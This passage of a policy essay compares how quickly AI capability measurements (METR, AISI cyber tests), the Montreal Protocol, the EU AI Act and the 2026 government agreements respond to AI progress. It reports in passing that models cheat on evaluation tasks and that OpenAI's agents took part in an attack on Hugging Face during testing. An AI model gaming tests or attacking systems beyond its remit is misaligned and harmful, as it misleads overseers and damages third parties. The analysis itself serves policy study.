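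The chart also has gaps. In May 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models it had not measured, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. AISI had tested GPT-5.5 by then, but only on cyber tasks.

### A cyber trend that changed twice in six months

AISI's cyber series shows how much fast measurement can change a government's expectations. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. AISI measured task length by timing human experts on just over a third of the tasks and using expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

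The table shows what a minister could have concluded at three dates, using the estimates in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last column extrapolates from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day. AISI did not make this projection and warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

| Date of estimate | Made public | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Eight-hour tasks expected |
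|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | December 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | Early 2029 |
| February 2026 | May 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | Late summer 2027 |
| May 2026 | May 2026 | No new figure; two models well above both trends | Unclear | Already happening in tests |

In November 2025, a minister would have expected to have about three years to prepare for AI that could do a day of expert hacking work. By February 2026, she would have expected to have a year and a half. In May, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six of its tasks of eight hours or more, and that GPT-5.5 had done so on five. Six tasks are a small sample, and the simulated systems are easier to attack than well-defended real ones, but these results would still have given her a good reason to prepare sooner.

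A minister outside Britain would have learned of the February estimate later, because it was internal and AISI took about three months to publish it. That is longer than the International AI Safety Report's publication lag of about two months. Outsiders did get an earlier warning from AISI's separate evaluation of Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Even the British government seems to have been surprised. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a statement carried by longform.social that cyber capabilities were "advancing much faster than we expected".

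The February estimate had looked fairly solid. It didn't depend heavily on any one model, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. But leaving out past models can't show whether new ones will follow the trend, and the next two did not. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

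A result can also go out of date without a new release. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed the second of AISI's two large attack simulations, in three of ten attempts.

### When models outgrow the tests

Once a model completes nearly every task in a test, the testers can tell that it is better than its predecessors but not by how much. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, because without this limit recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but those results understate what an attacker who paid for more tokens could get from the same model.

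METR has the same problem. Most of the tasks behind its first estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the larger set it introduced in January 2026 take 16 hours or more, so METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and estimated the times for the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR researcher David Rein told readers of the chart that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee).

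Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly, so the true value could lie anywhere in between. The two figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at the fast rate used earlier. Even if METR published its results the day a model came out, cheating could therefore create more uncertainty than a year's delay would.

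Harder tests take time to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulation of a research company's network. At the fast rate, time horizons more than double in five months. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in just over five hours, and AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that the test "was solved the first time we used it", according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. Narayan said the government had not expected any model to solve it until 2027. The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI now needs another test, and a model may solve that one on first use too.

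METR published its own update on 20 November. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure. Their new set includes much longer tasks than the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. This account is second-hand but broadly in line with the earlier fast estimates. The result appeared 11 weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, which matches the slowest case in the table above.

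The update also includes tasks that software cannot grade. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the more open-ended tests. These tests will probably slow the series, because people have to judge the answers.

### Errors in the measurements

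METR and Epoch AI have both corrected published results. In March 2026 METR fixed a curve-fitting error, which lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or just over a month of progress at the fast rate, so readers who missed the correction were not badly misled.

Epoch AI had a bigger problem with FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics questions. In June 2026 it published a revised version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Eight months earlier, the expert-reviewed report by Bengio and colleagues had relied on the faulty version, citing a rise in the best score from about 10% to 25% as evidence of progress. The rise was probably real, since errors in an answer key usually lower a model's score, but the percentages were less precise than they appeared.

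METR's human completion times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide time horizons by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time hardly changes in either case. But if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and testing that would require data METR had not released.

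Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If this is right, the steady line on METR's chart overstates how much models improved while they were in that range and understates how much they have improved since.

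In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace human workers, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks seldom penalize mistakes or require a model to use limited resources efficiently. These are good reasons not to read the time horizon as a forecast for jobs. They matter less to an official who wants to know whether this year's models are better than last year's at the same tasks, because the tasks are equally realistic for both.

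### Testing depends on the developers

In September 2026 AISI lost access to some of the models it most wanted to test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first, although the company had given similar American bodies access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold the models they launched on 22 September until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published the article.

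The following month, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all of them. He acknowledged in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access depends on voluntary agreements, so a company or the American government can end it at short notice. A gap of a few weeks matters little to an annual report, but it can remove the newest result from a series whose main advantage is speed.

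Public testing also misses the models that companies use internally before releasing them. METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence of how much this matters. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development) that METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, based partly on test scores for three models better than any the public had seen.

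People who saw only the public models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index has also risen slightly faster than the public one, gaining 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two periods differ, so this is much weaker evidence than METR's.

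METR got access on the condition that Anthropic decided what the public could read. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some researchers at rival companies found the public version lacking in rigour, largely because of the redactions. These researchers have an interest in doubting a competitor's progress, but outsiders cannot show that they are wrong without the redacted evidence. Governments could partly fix this by requiring developers to give evaluators access and let them decide what to redact, except where there are genuine security risks.

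### What a slower report can add

The slower assessments take many of their capability figures from these series, including METR's time horizons. Readers who only want the current figure can get it directly from the testers.

A slow report can compare tests that their makers publish separately. The October 2025 Key Update did this with its evidence on memorised problems and wrong answer keys, which a chart of scores would not have shown an official. The reports also cover employment, scams and other effects on people that a model's test score does not measure. The three series are narrow by design. AISI's trend covers only cyber tasks, and METR's covers mostly software.

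The other addition is political. No group of governments has approved any of the three series, and one comes from a single government's institute. A Chinese or Indian negotiator has little reason to accept a British estimate of how dangerous an AI model is, particularly if her own experts could not test the model. She has more reason to accept a figure that a panel including experts from her country has checked, even if it is several months older.

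Figures published quickly can also follow an agreed method, as Forster's yearly climate updates do. For AI, the UN panel or Bengio's team could choose a few data series and decide in advance how to score cheating and when a test has become too easy. The testers would then publish new values every month. Governments would have to agree on the method only every year or two, and a negotiator could use last month's figure without reopening the argument about how to calculate it.

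## Revising limits without a new treaty or law: the Montreal Protocol and the EU AI Act

Agreeing on a method and then publishing monthly figures separates what should stay fixed from what has to change quickly. Governments can do something similar with legal limits by negotiating the framework once, slowly, and including a quicker procedure for changing the numbers in it. SALT I had no such procedure, so the two governments could correct its limits only by negotiating again. The Geneva drafters have tried to avoid the problem by not naming any technology, but many limits need numbers that will go out of date.

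### A treaty that its parties could tighten

The best-known example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. At first, the treaty limited eight chemicals that destroy ozone: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers.

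Talks on the protocol opened in December 1986, and governments signed it a little over nine months later, on 16 September 1987. As with the test ban, this count leaves out earlier work. Talks on the ozone layer began in January 1982 and led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework treaty that set no limits. Counting from January 1982, governments took 68 months to agree on the first limits.

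British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Scientists still disagreed about its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. This was an early case of the evidence dilemma, and the negotiators responded by accepting a moderate limit at once and making it easy to change.

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, in UNEP's edition, requires the parties to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. Article 2, paragraph 9, lets them change an existing limit, which the treaty calls an adjustment. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal. According to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision binds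 all parties and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the UN secretary-general, notifies them. Parties don't have to ratify it, and those that voted against it must still comply.

At first, the two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the biggest consumers a joint veto. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties. The parties seem never to have needed a vote on an adjustment, but the possibility of one probably affects the bargaining, because a government that holds out for too long can be outvoted. An IPCC member that blocks a timetable doesn't face that risk.

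### CFCs, from a halving to a phase-out

The next table shows how the limits on CFCs changed for richer countries, as cuts from each country's 1986 level. Most developing countries had an extra ten years to comply.

| Version | Agreed | In force | Main cuts | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 20% from Jul 1993, 50% from Jul 1998 | None |
| London adjustment | Jun 1990 | Mar 1991 | 50% from Jan 1995, 85% from Jan 1997 | Jan 2000 |
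| Copenhagen adjustment | Nov 1992 | Sep 1993 | 75% from Jan 1994 | Jan 1996 |

In just over five years, the parties turned a 50% cut by 1998 into a phase-out by 1996, with exceptions for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The original text also let them cancel the 50% cut by a two-thirds vote, if the majority represented two-thirds of consumption.

New evidence explains much of the change. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that the ozone layer was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Expert assessments in 1989 and 1991 preceded the two adjustments. The adjustment procedure was only part of the reason for the change, since governments and the leading manufacturer had come to want much the same thing. But without it, every government would have had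 to ratify the new dates for each adjustment.

An adjustment can change only a few words of the treaty. In December 1995 the parties tightened a cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which manufacturers used as substitutes for CFCs. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight". The change took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months after the meeting, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

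Even this procedure is slow compared with AI progress. About two years passed between the 1991 assessment and the 75% cut that followed from it, long enough for the AI time horizon to double three to six times. In the four years allowed between assessments, it would double from almost seven to 12 times.

### New chemicals needed a slower procedure

To add a substance to the Montreal Protocol, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At London in 1990 and again at Copenhagen in 1992, they adopted both an amendment and adjustments to existing limits. The London adjustments took effect after eight months and the amendment after 25. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect after ten months and the amendment, which added HCFCs, after 19.

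Manufacturers later replaced many HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which barely affect ozone but strongly warm the climate. In October 2016 the parties agreed to limit HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment. It entered into force 26 months later, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

Adjustment therefore worked well for tightening limits on chemicals already on the list, but it couldn't be used to limit a new chemical that the industry switched to. When a company changes how it makes its product, governments may have to return to the slower procedure.

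### How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act

The European Union had this problem with its AI Act before the law was finished. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by intended use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A general-purpose model did not fit this scheme because its developer can't know everything customers will use it for.

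The EU's member governments had started drafting rules for general-purpose AI systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, the governments and the European Parliament added a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the draft law.

| Step | Date | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 19 before |
| Governments and Parliament agree on the main contents | December 2023 | 12 |
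| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Commission can investigate and fine these developers | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| Duties extend to models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 56 |

The last date comes from Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. In the 44 months between ChatGPT's release and the start of enforcement, the time horizon would double 11 times at the fast rate or about six times at the slow rate. The process could have taken longer, but ChatGPT appeared while the Act was still a draft, and adding a chapter to a draft is much easier than reopening a finished law.

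All developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft.

### The Act's quick procedures

The legislators expected the technology to keep changing and left several decisions to faster procedures.

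| Procedure | Available from | Use by December 2026 | Time involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of systemic risk above a compute threshold | August 2025 | Applies automatically | Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission |
| New threshold by delegated act | August 2024 | Apparently none | 3 to 6 months after adoption, plus drafting |
| Code of practice | August 2024 | Published July 2025 | Just over 9 months of drafting |
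| Alert from the scientific panel | August 2026 | None made public | Depends on a majority of 60 experts |
| Formal request for information | August 2026 | First sent 29 August 2026 | 27 days after the power began |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have the capabilities that bring the extra duties if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer chip performs. The Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, it first consults experts from each member state. After it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The change takes effect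 if neither objects.

The AI Act's procedure is faster than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, where the notice period and the wait for entry into force alone add up to a year. It is also easier to stop, since an objection from either Parliament or the Council is enough.

The code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties, though they may choose another way to comply. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants, and published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline but 23 days before the duties began. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter lets developers define the capability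 levels at which they will add safeguards. Developers can therefore update the levels as quickly as their models improve, but this leaves the choice of levels to the companies being regulated.

The Commission can also publish guidelines on how it interprets the law, without waiting for objections from Parliament or the Council. It issued guidelines for general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, partly to answer companies' complaints about the regulatory burden, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

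The scientific panel of 60 independent experts, again including Bengio, advises the European Commission. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or should count as a systemic-risk model. At least half of the members plus one have to agree. The Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The meeting took place 80 days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and after the UN panel had published its brief. No alert seems to have followed, but the members work under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders might not hear of one.

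The Commission used its investigative powers much sooner. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of requests about safety and security, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Requests are only a preliminary step, and the AI Office, which handles them for the Commission, has about 125 staff. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and a fast legal procedure couldn't have shortened that wait.

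### A threshold with no agreed direction

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the 10^25 threshold already looked outdated in July 2025, before the duties had begun. France and Germany wanted to raise it and spare their own companies some of the burden, and experts including Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

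Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The consolidated law of 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25, and no later change seems to have followed. The Commission has thus gone 28 months without using its power to change the threshold, although the procedure after adoption takes at most six months.

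One likely reason is that the right direction depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the most capable models of the day has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which grows four- to fivefold a year, according to the International AI Safety Report. At that rate, it would have grown 64- to 125-fold in the three years since the legislators agreed on 10^25, so the equivalent threshold today would be around 10^27.

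If the threshold should instead catch every model above a fixed level of capability, it has to fall, because developers keep getting the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language models halved about every eight months. Three years at that pace is 4.5 halvings, which would cut the threshold by a factor of 23, to about 4 × 10^23. Their estimate covers an earlier period and may not hold exactly, but the two approaches give thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

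Article 51 supports both readings. It gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the threshold, which suggests lowering it, but it also calls for the threshold to reflect the "state of the art", which suggests raising it. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that systemic risk in the Act works more as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models than as a concrete threshold. If so, the Commission could not set the threshold from better measurements alone. It was easier to set limits from the ozone assessments because everyone agreed that less damage to the ozone layer was better, so evidence of greater damage meant tighter limits.

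### The Omnibus law of 2026

Meanwhile, the EU changed another part of the Act by ordinary legislation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. These duties rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that tell companies how to comply. The standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

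The Commission wanted to link the new dates to the availability of standards. Governments complained that this lacked clear criteria and predictability, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties*. The talks broke down once over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

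| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates, so companies shouldn't count on another extension even if standards are late again. The Omnibus loosened rules, but it also added some prohibitions and enforcement tools.

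There is a reasonable case for the delay, since companies would otherwise have had to follow rules before they knew in detail how to comply. But the delay also shows that a flexible framework can be held up by the standards it depends on. The Act left the details to standards so that experts could update them without a new law, and the first standards took longer than legislators had allowed.

The Omnibus is also evidence against the idea that procedure holds regulators back. It went through the full legislative process in just over eight months, from proposal to entry into force, because it had a deadline and enough governments wanted the change. The threshold could be changed through a quicker procedure, but it had no deadline and governments agreed less on what they wanted.

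### When capability no longer tracks compute

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals whose harm per tonne stays about the same from year to year. It weights each tonne by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, the damage it does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. HCFC-22, a common substitute, has a potential of 0.055. The parties can adjust these weights when measurements improve, but the underlying chemistry doesn't change, so a tonne of CFC-11 released in 1996 was about as harmful as a tonne released in 1986.

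An operation of training compute has no such fixed weight. This became obvious in late 2024, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 improved largely by using more computing power on each question. The Act counts the computation developers use to improve a model before release, including training it to reason, but not the computation the model uses to answer questions after release. Two customers can therefore get very different results from the same model, with the same training compute, if one lets it use more computation per question, as the token limit in AISI's cyber tests showed.

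DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows how a capable model can stay below the threshold. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters used for each token times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens for R1's base model, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The further training that turned it into a reasoning model seems to have added comparatively little compute. Yet DeepSeek reported mathematics and programming results close to those of OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time.

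Training compute is easier to measure than the danger itself, as launchers were in SALT I. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so the Commission can learn about a large model before anyone can test it. Test scores come later, and developers or their models can distort them by cheating or memorising answers. Compute therefore makes sense as an early warning if regulators also look for dangerous models below the threshold.

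The Act does let the Commission designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on its test results, number of users and other criteria. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* argues that the Act was designed for technological acceleration because it assesses models by their capabilities and potential impact rather than from a fixed list. This is true of the legal text, but the Commission put further work on the designation criteria low on its list for 2026, so in practice the compute threshold matters more than the legislators probably intended.

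A delegated act could go further than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, because it can add new benchmarks and indicators as well as change existing numbers. The Commission could, for example, presume systemic risk when a model's time horizon passes a stated length. But models keep becoming too capable for the tests that measure time horizon, and each correction to the rule could take six months. The Commission might do better to specify who tests the models and how they choose the tests, though developers would find such a rule harder to predict.

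The quick procedures may not be able to close some gaps. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing and development. The Commission disagrees and says it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. If the four members are right, closing the gap would require an amending law like the Omnibus.

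## The agreements of 2026 and the proposal to slow AI development

After the Hugging Face break-in, governments agreed on political texts much faster than they could have passed a law. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had taken part in the attack, and three responses followed within nine days of each other in late September.

| Text | Date | Days since the disclosure | Parties | What they undertook | Check on compliance |
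|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for control of frontier AI | 21 September | 62 | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing binding | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 25 September | 66 | United States, China | To meet again by November and set up the channel | None announced |
| White House accord | 29 September | 70 | President Trump and six companies | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | The auditor, with no legal enforcement |

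The disclosure is the clearest common trigger, but others included further incidents and appeals from AI executives. The timing also helped, since world leaders go to New York every September for the UN General Assembly and Xi Jinping was in Washington the same week.

### The leaders' declaration

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Two of its 22 signatures are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen's for the European Commission, so it represents fewer than 22 countries, although news reports often credit it to 22.

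The signatories want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only governments can make testing mandatory, so the leaders could have directed that part of the request to their own governments. The signatories also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

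The text creates no agency and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France, where most of the companies building frontier AI are based, were not among the signatories at the launch.

Stubb told Politico he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre hoped the G7 would take it up, as would Britain during its coming G20 presidency. António Guterres welcomed the declaration, but in November he was still calling for talks to begin.

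### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with Trump, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among its terms. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

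Two weeks earlier, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The government now has someone to follow up on the promises, but the accord itself sets no penalty for companies that break them.

An auditor's value depends on what the company lets it see and publish. Under a voluntary accord, a company could restrict its auditor's report much as Anthropic restricted METR's.

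### Did the US–China exchange take place?

The two governments held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their leaders then agreed to make it ongoing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026". Both governments also announced a channel for AI incidents.

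The only precise date for the dialogue appears in the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. No account of that meeting seems to have appeared by the end of the month, so it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this was probably not the planned dialogue, because the Chinese magazine Caixin still listed the dialogue as scheduled for November when it published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) five days later.

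The channel also lacked most of the arrangements it needed to operate. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash.

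Chinese negotiators appear to have wanted more detail. The commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, drew on conversations with people close to the talks. It said the aims for November included a shared classification of risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if a government failed to report one.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below their state's reporting threshold, so under similar rules the US government might have had nothing official to pass on to China.

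Even a fully staffed channel can only relay incidents that a developer has noticed. OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the break-in ended. If its agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, the Chinese government could have spent those six days wondering whether the American government was responsible.

By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Moscow–Washington hotline agreement in June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line was working ten weeks later. An annex specified the circuits and equipment. The AI channel took about a quarter of the time to go from trigger to announcement, but no equivalent annex has been published.

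### A promise made aloud in Shenzhen

The November summit produced a new understanding about military AI. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

The first of these rules would cover a single drone choosing a tank, which the second would probably allow. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

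No written statement from the summit contains the understanding on human control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term). In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that AI must always remain under human control and does not mention weapons. That week in Geneva, the United States and other states opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. Making the promise orally let the two leaders agree within an hour-long meeting, but they may not have agreed to the same thing.

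### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) had asked much more of governments. It called for an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Its examples included letting AI control nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human approval. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN scientific panel, announced the call at the General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 200 public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

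No such agreement existed in December 2026, and governments do not seem to have started negotiating one. The September declaration mentions thresholds but leaves them to a future institution. In Geneva, the group working on autonomous weapons has until 2028 to draft its text.

The call allowed governments 15 months, longer than they took to negotiate either the Montreal Protocol or New START. But supporters of red lines had no earlier treaty like the ones those negotiators built on, and no accepted way to check whether a model had crossed a line.

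### Was speed bought with weak promises?

All three September texts left the hardest questions for later. Diplomats would almost certainly have missed the 25 September date if they had first had to define an "incident" or a capability threshold.

But the governments and companies involved might not have accepted stronger duties even with more time. Before the Washington summit, Trump said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's results may be close to the most that US–China relations can accommodate. The two governments had eight more weeks before Shenzhen, where they made an even less formal promise.

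Other cases are also evidence against a simple trade-off between speed and strength. The EU's Omnibus law bound companies in 27 countries just over eight months after the Commission proposed it, and New START provided for inspections. In both cases, most of the definitions and institutions already existed when the talks began. The texts of September 2026 seem to have been weak because the parties wanted few obligations and had little to build on, and quick to negotiate because weak texts are easy to agree on.

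These voluntary promises still have some use. A leader who has promised a dialogue is easier to press for a date, and a company that has promised an auditor can be asked to name one. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests was also voluntary, and the three powers still negotiating a treaty in Geneva refrained from testing for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

### The proposal to slow the technology

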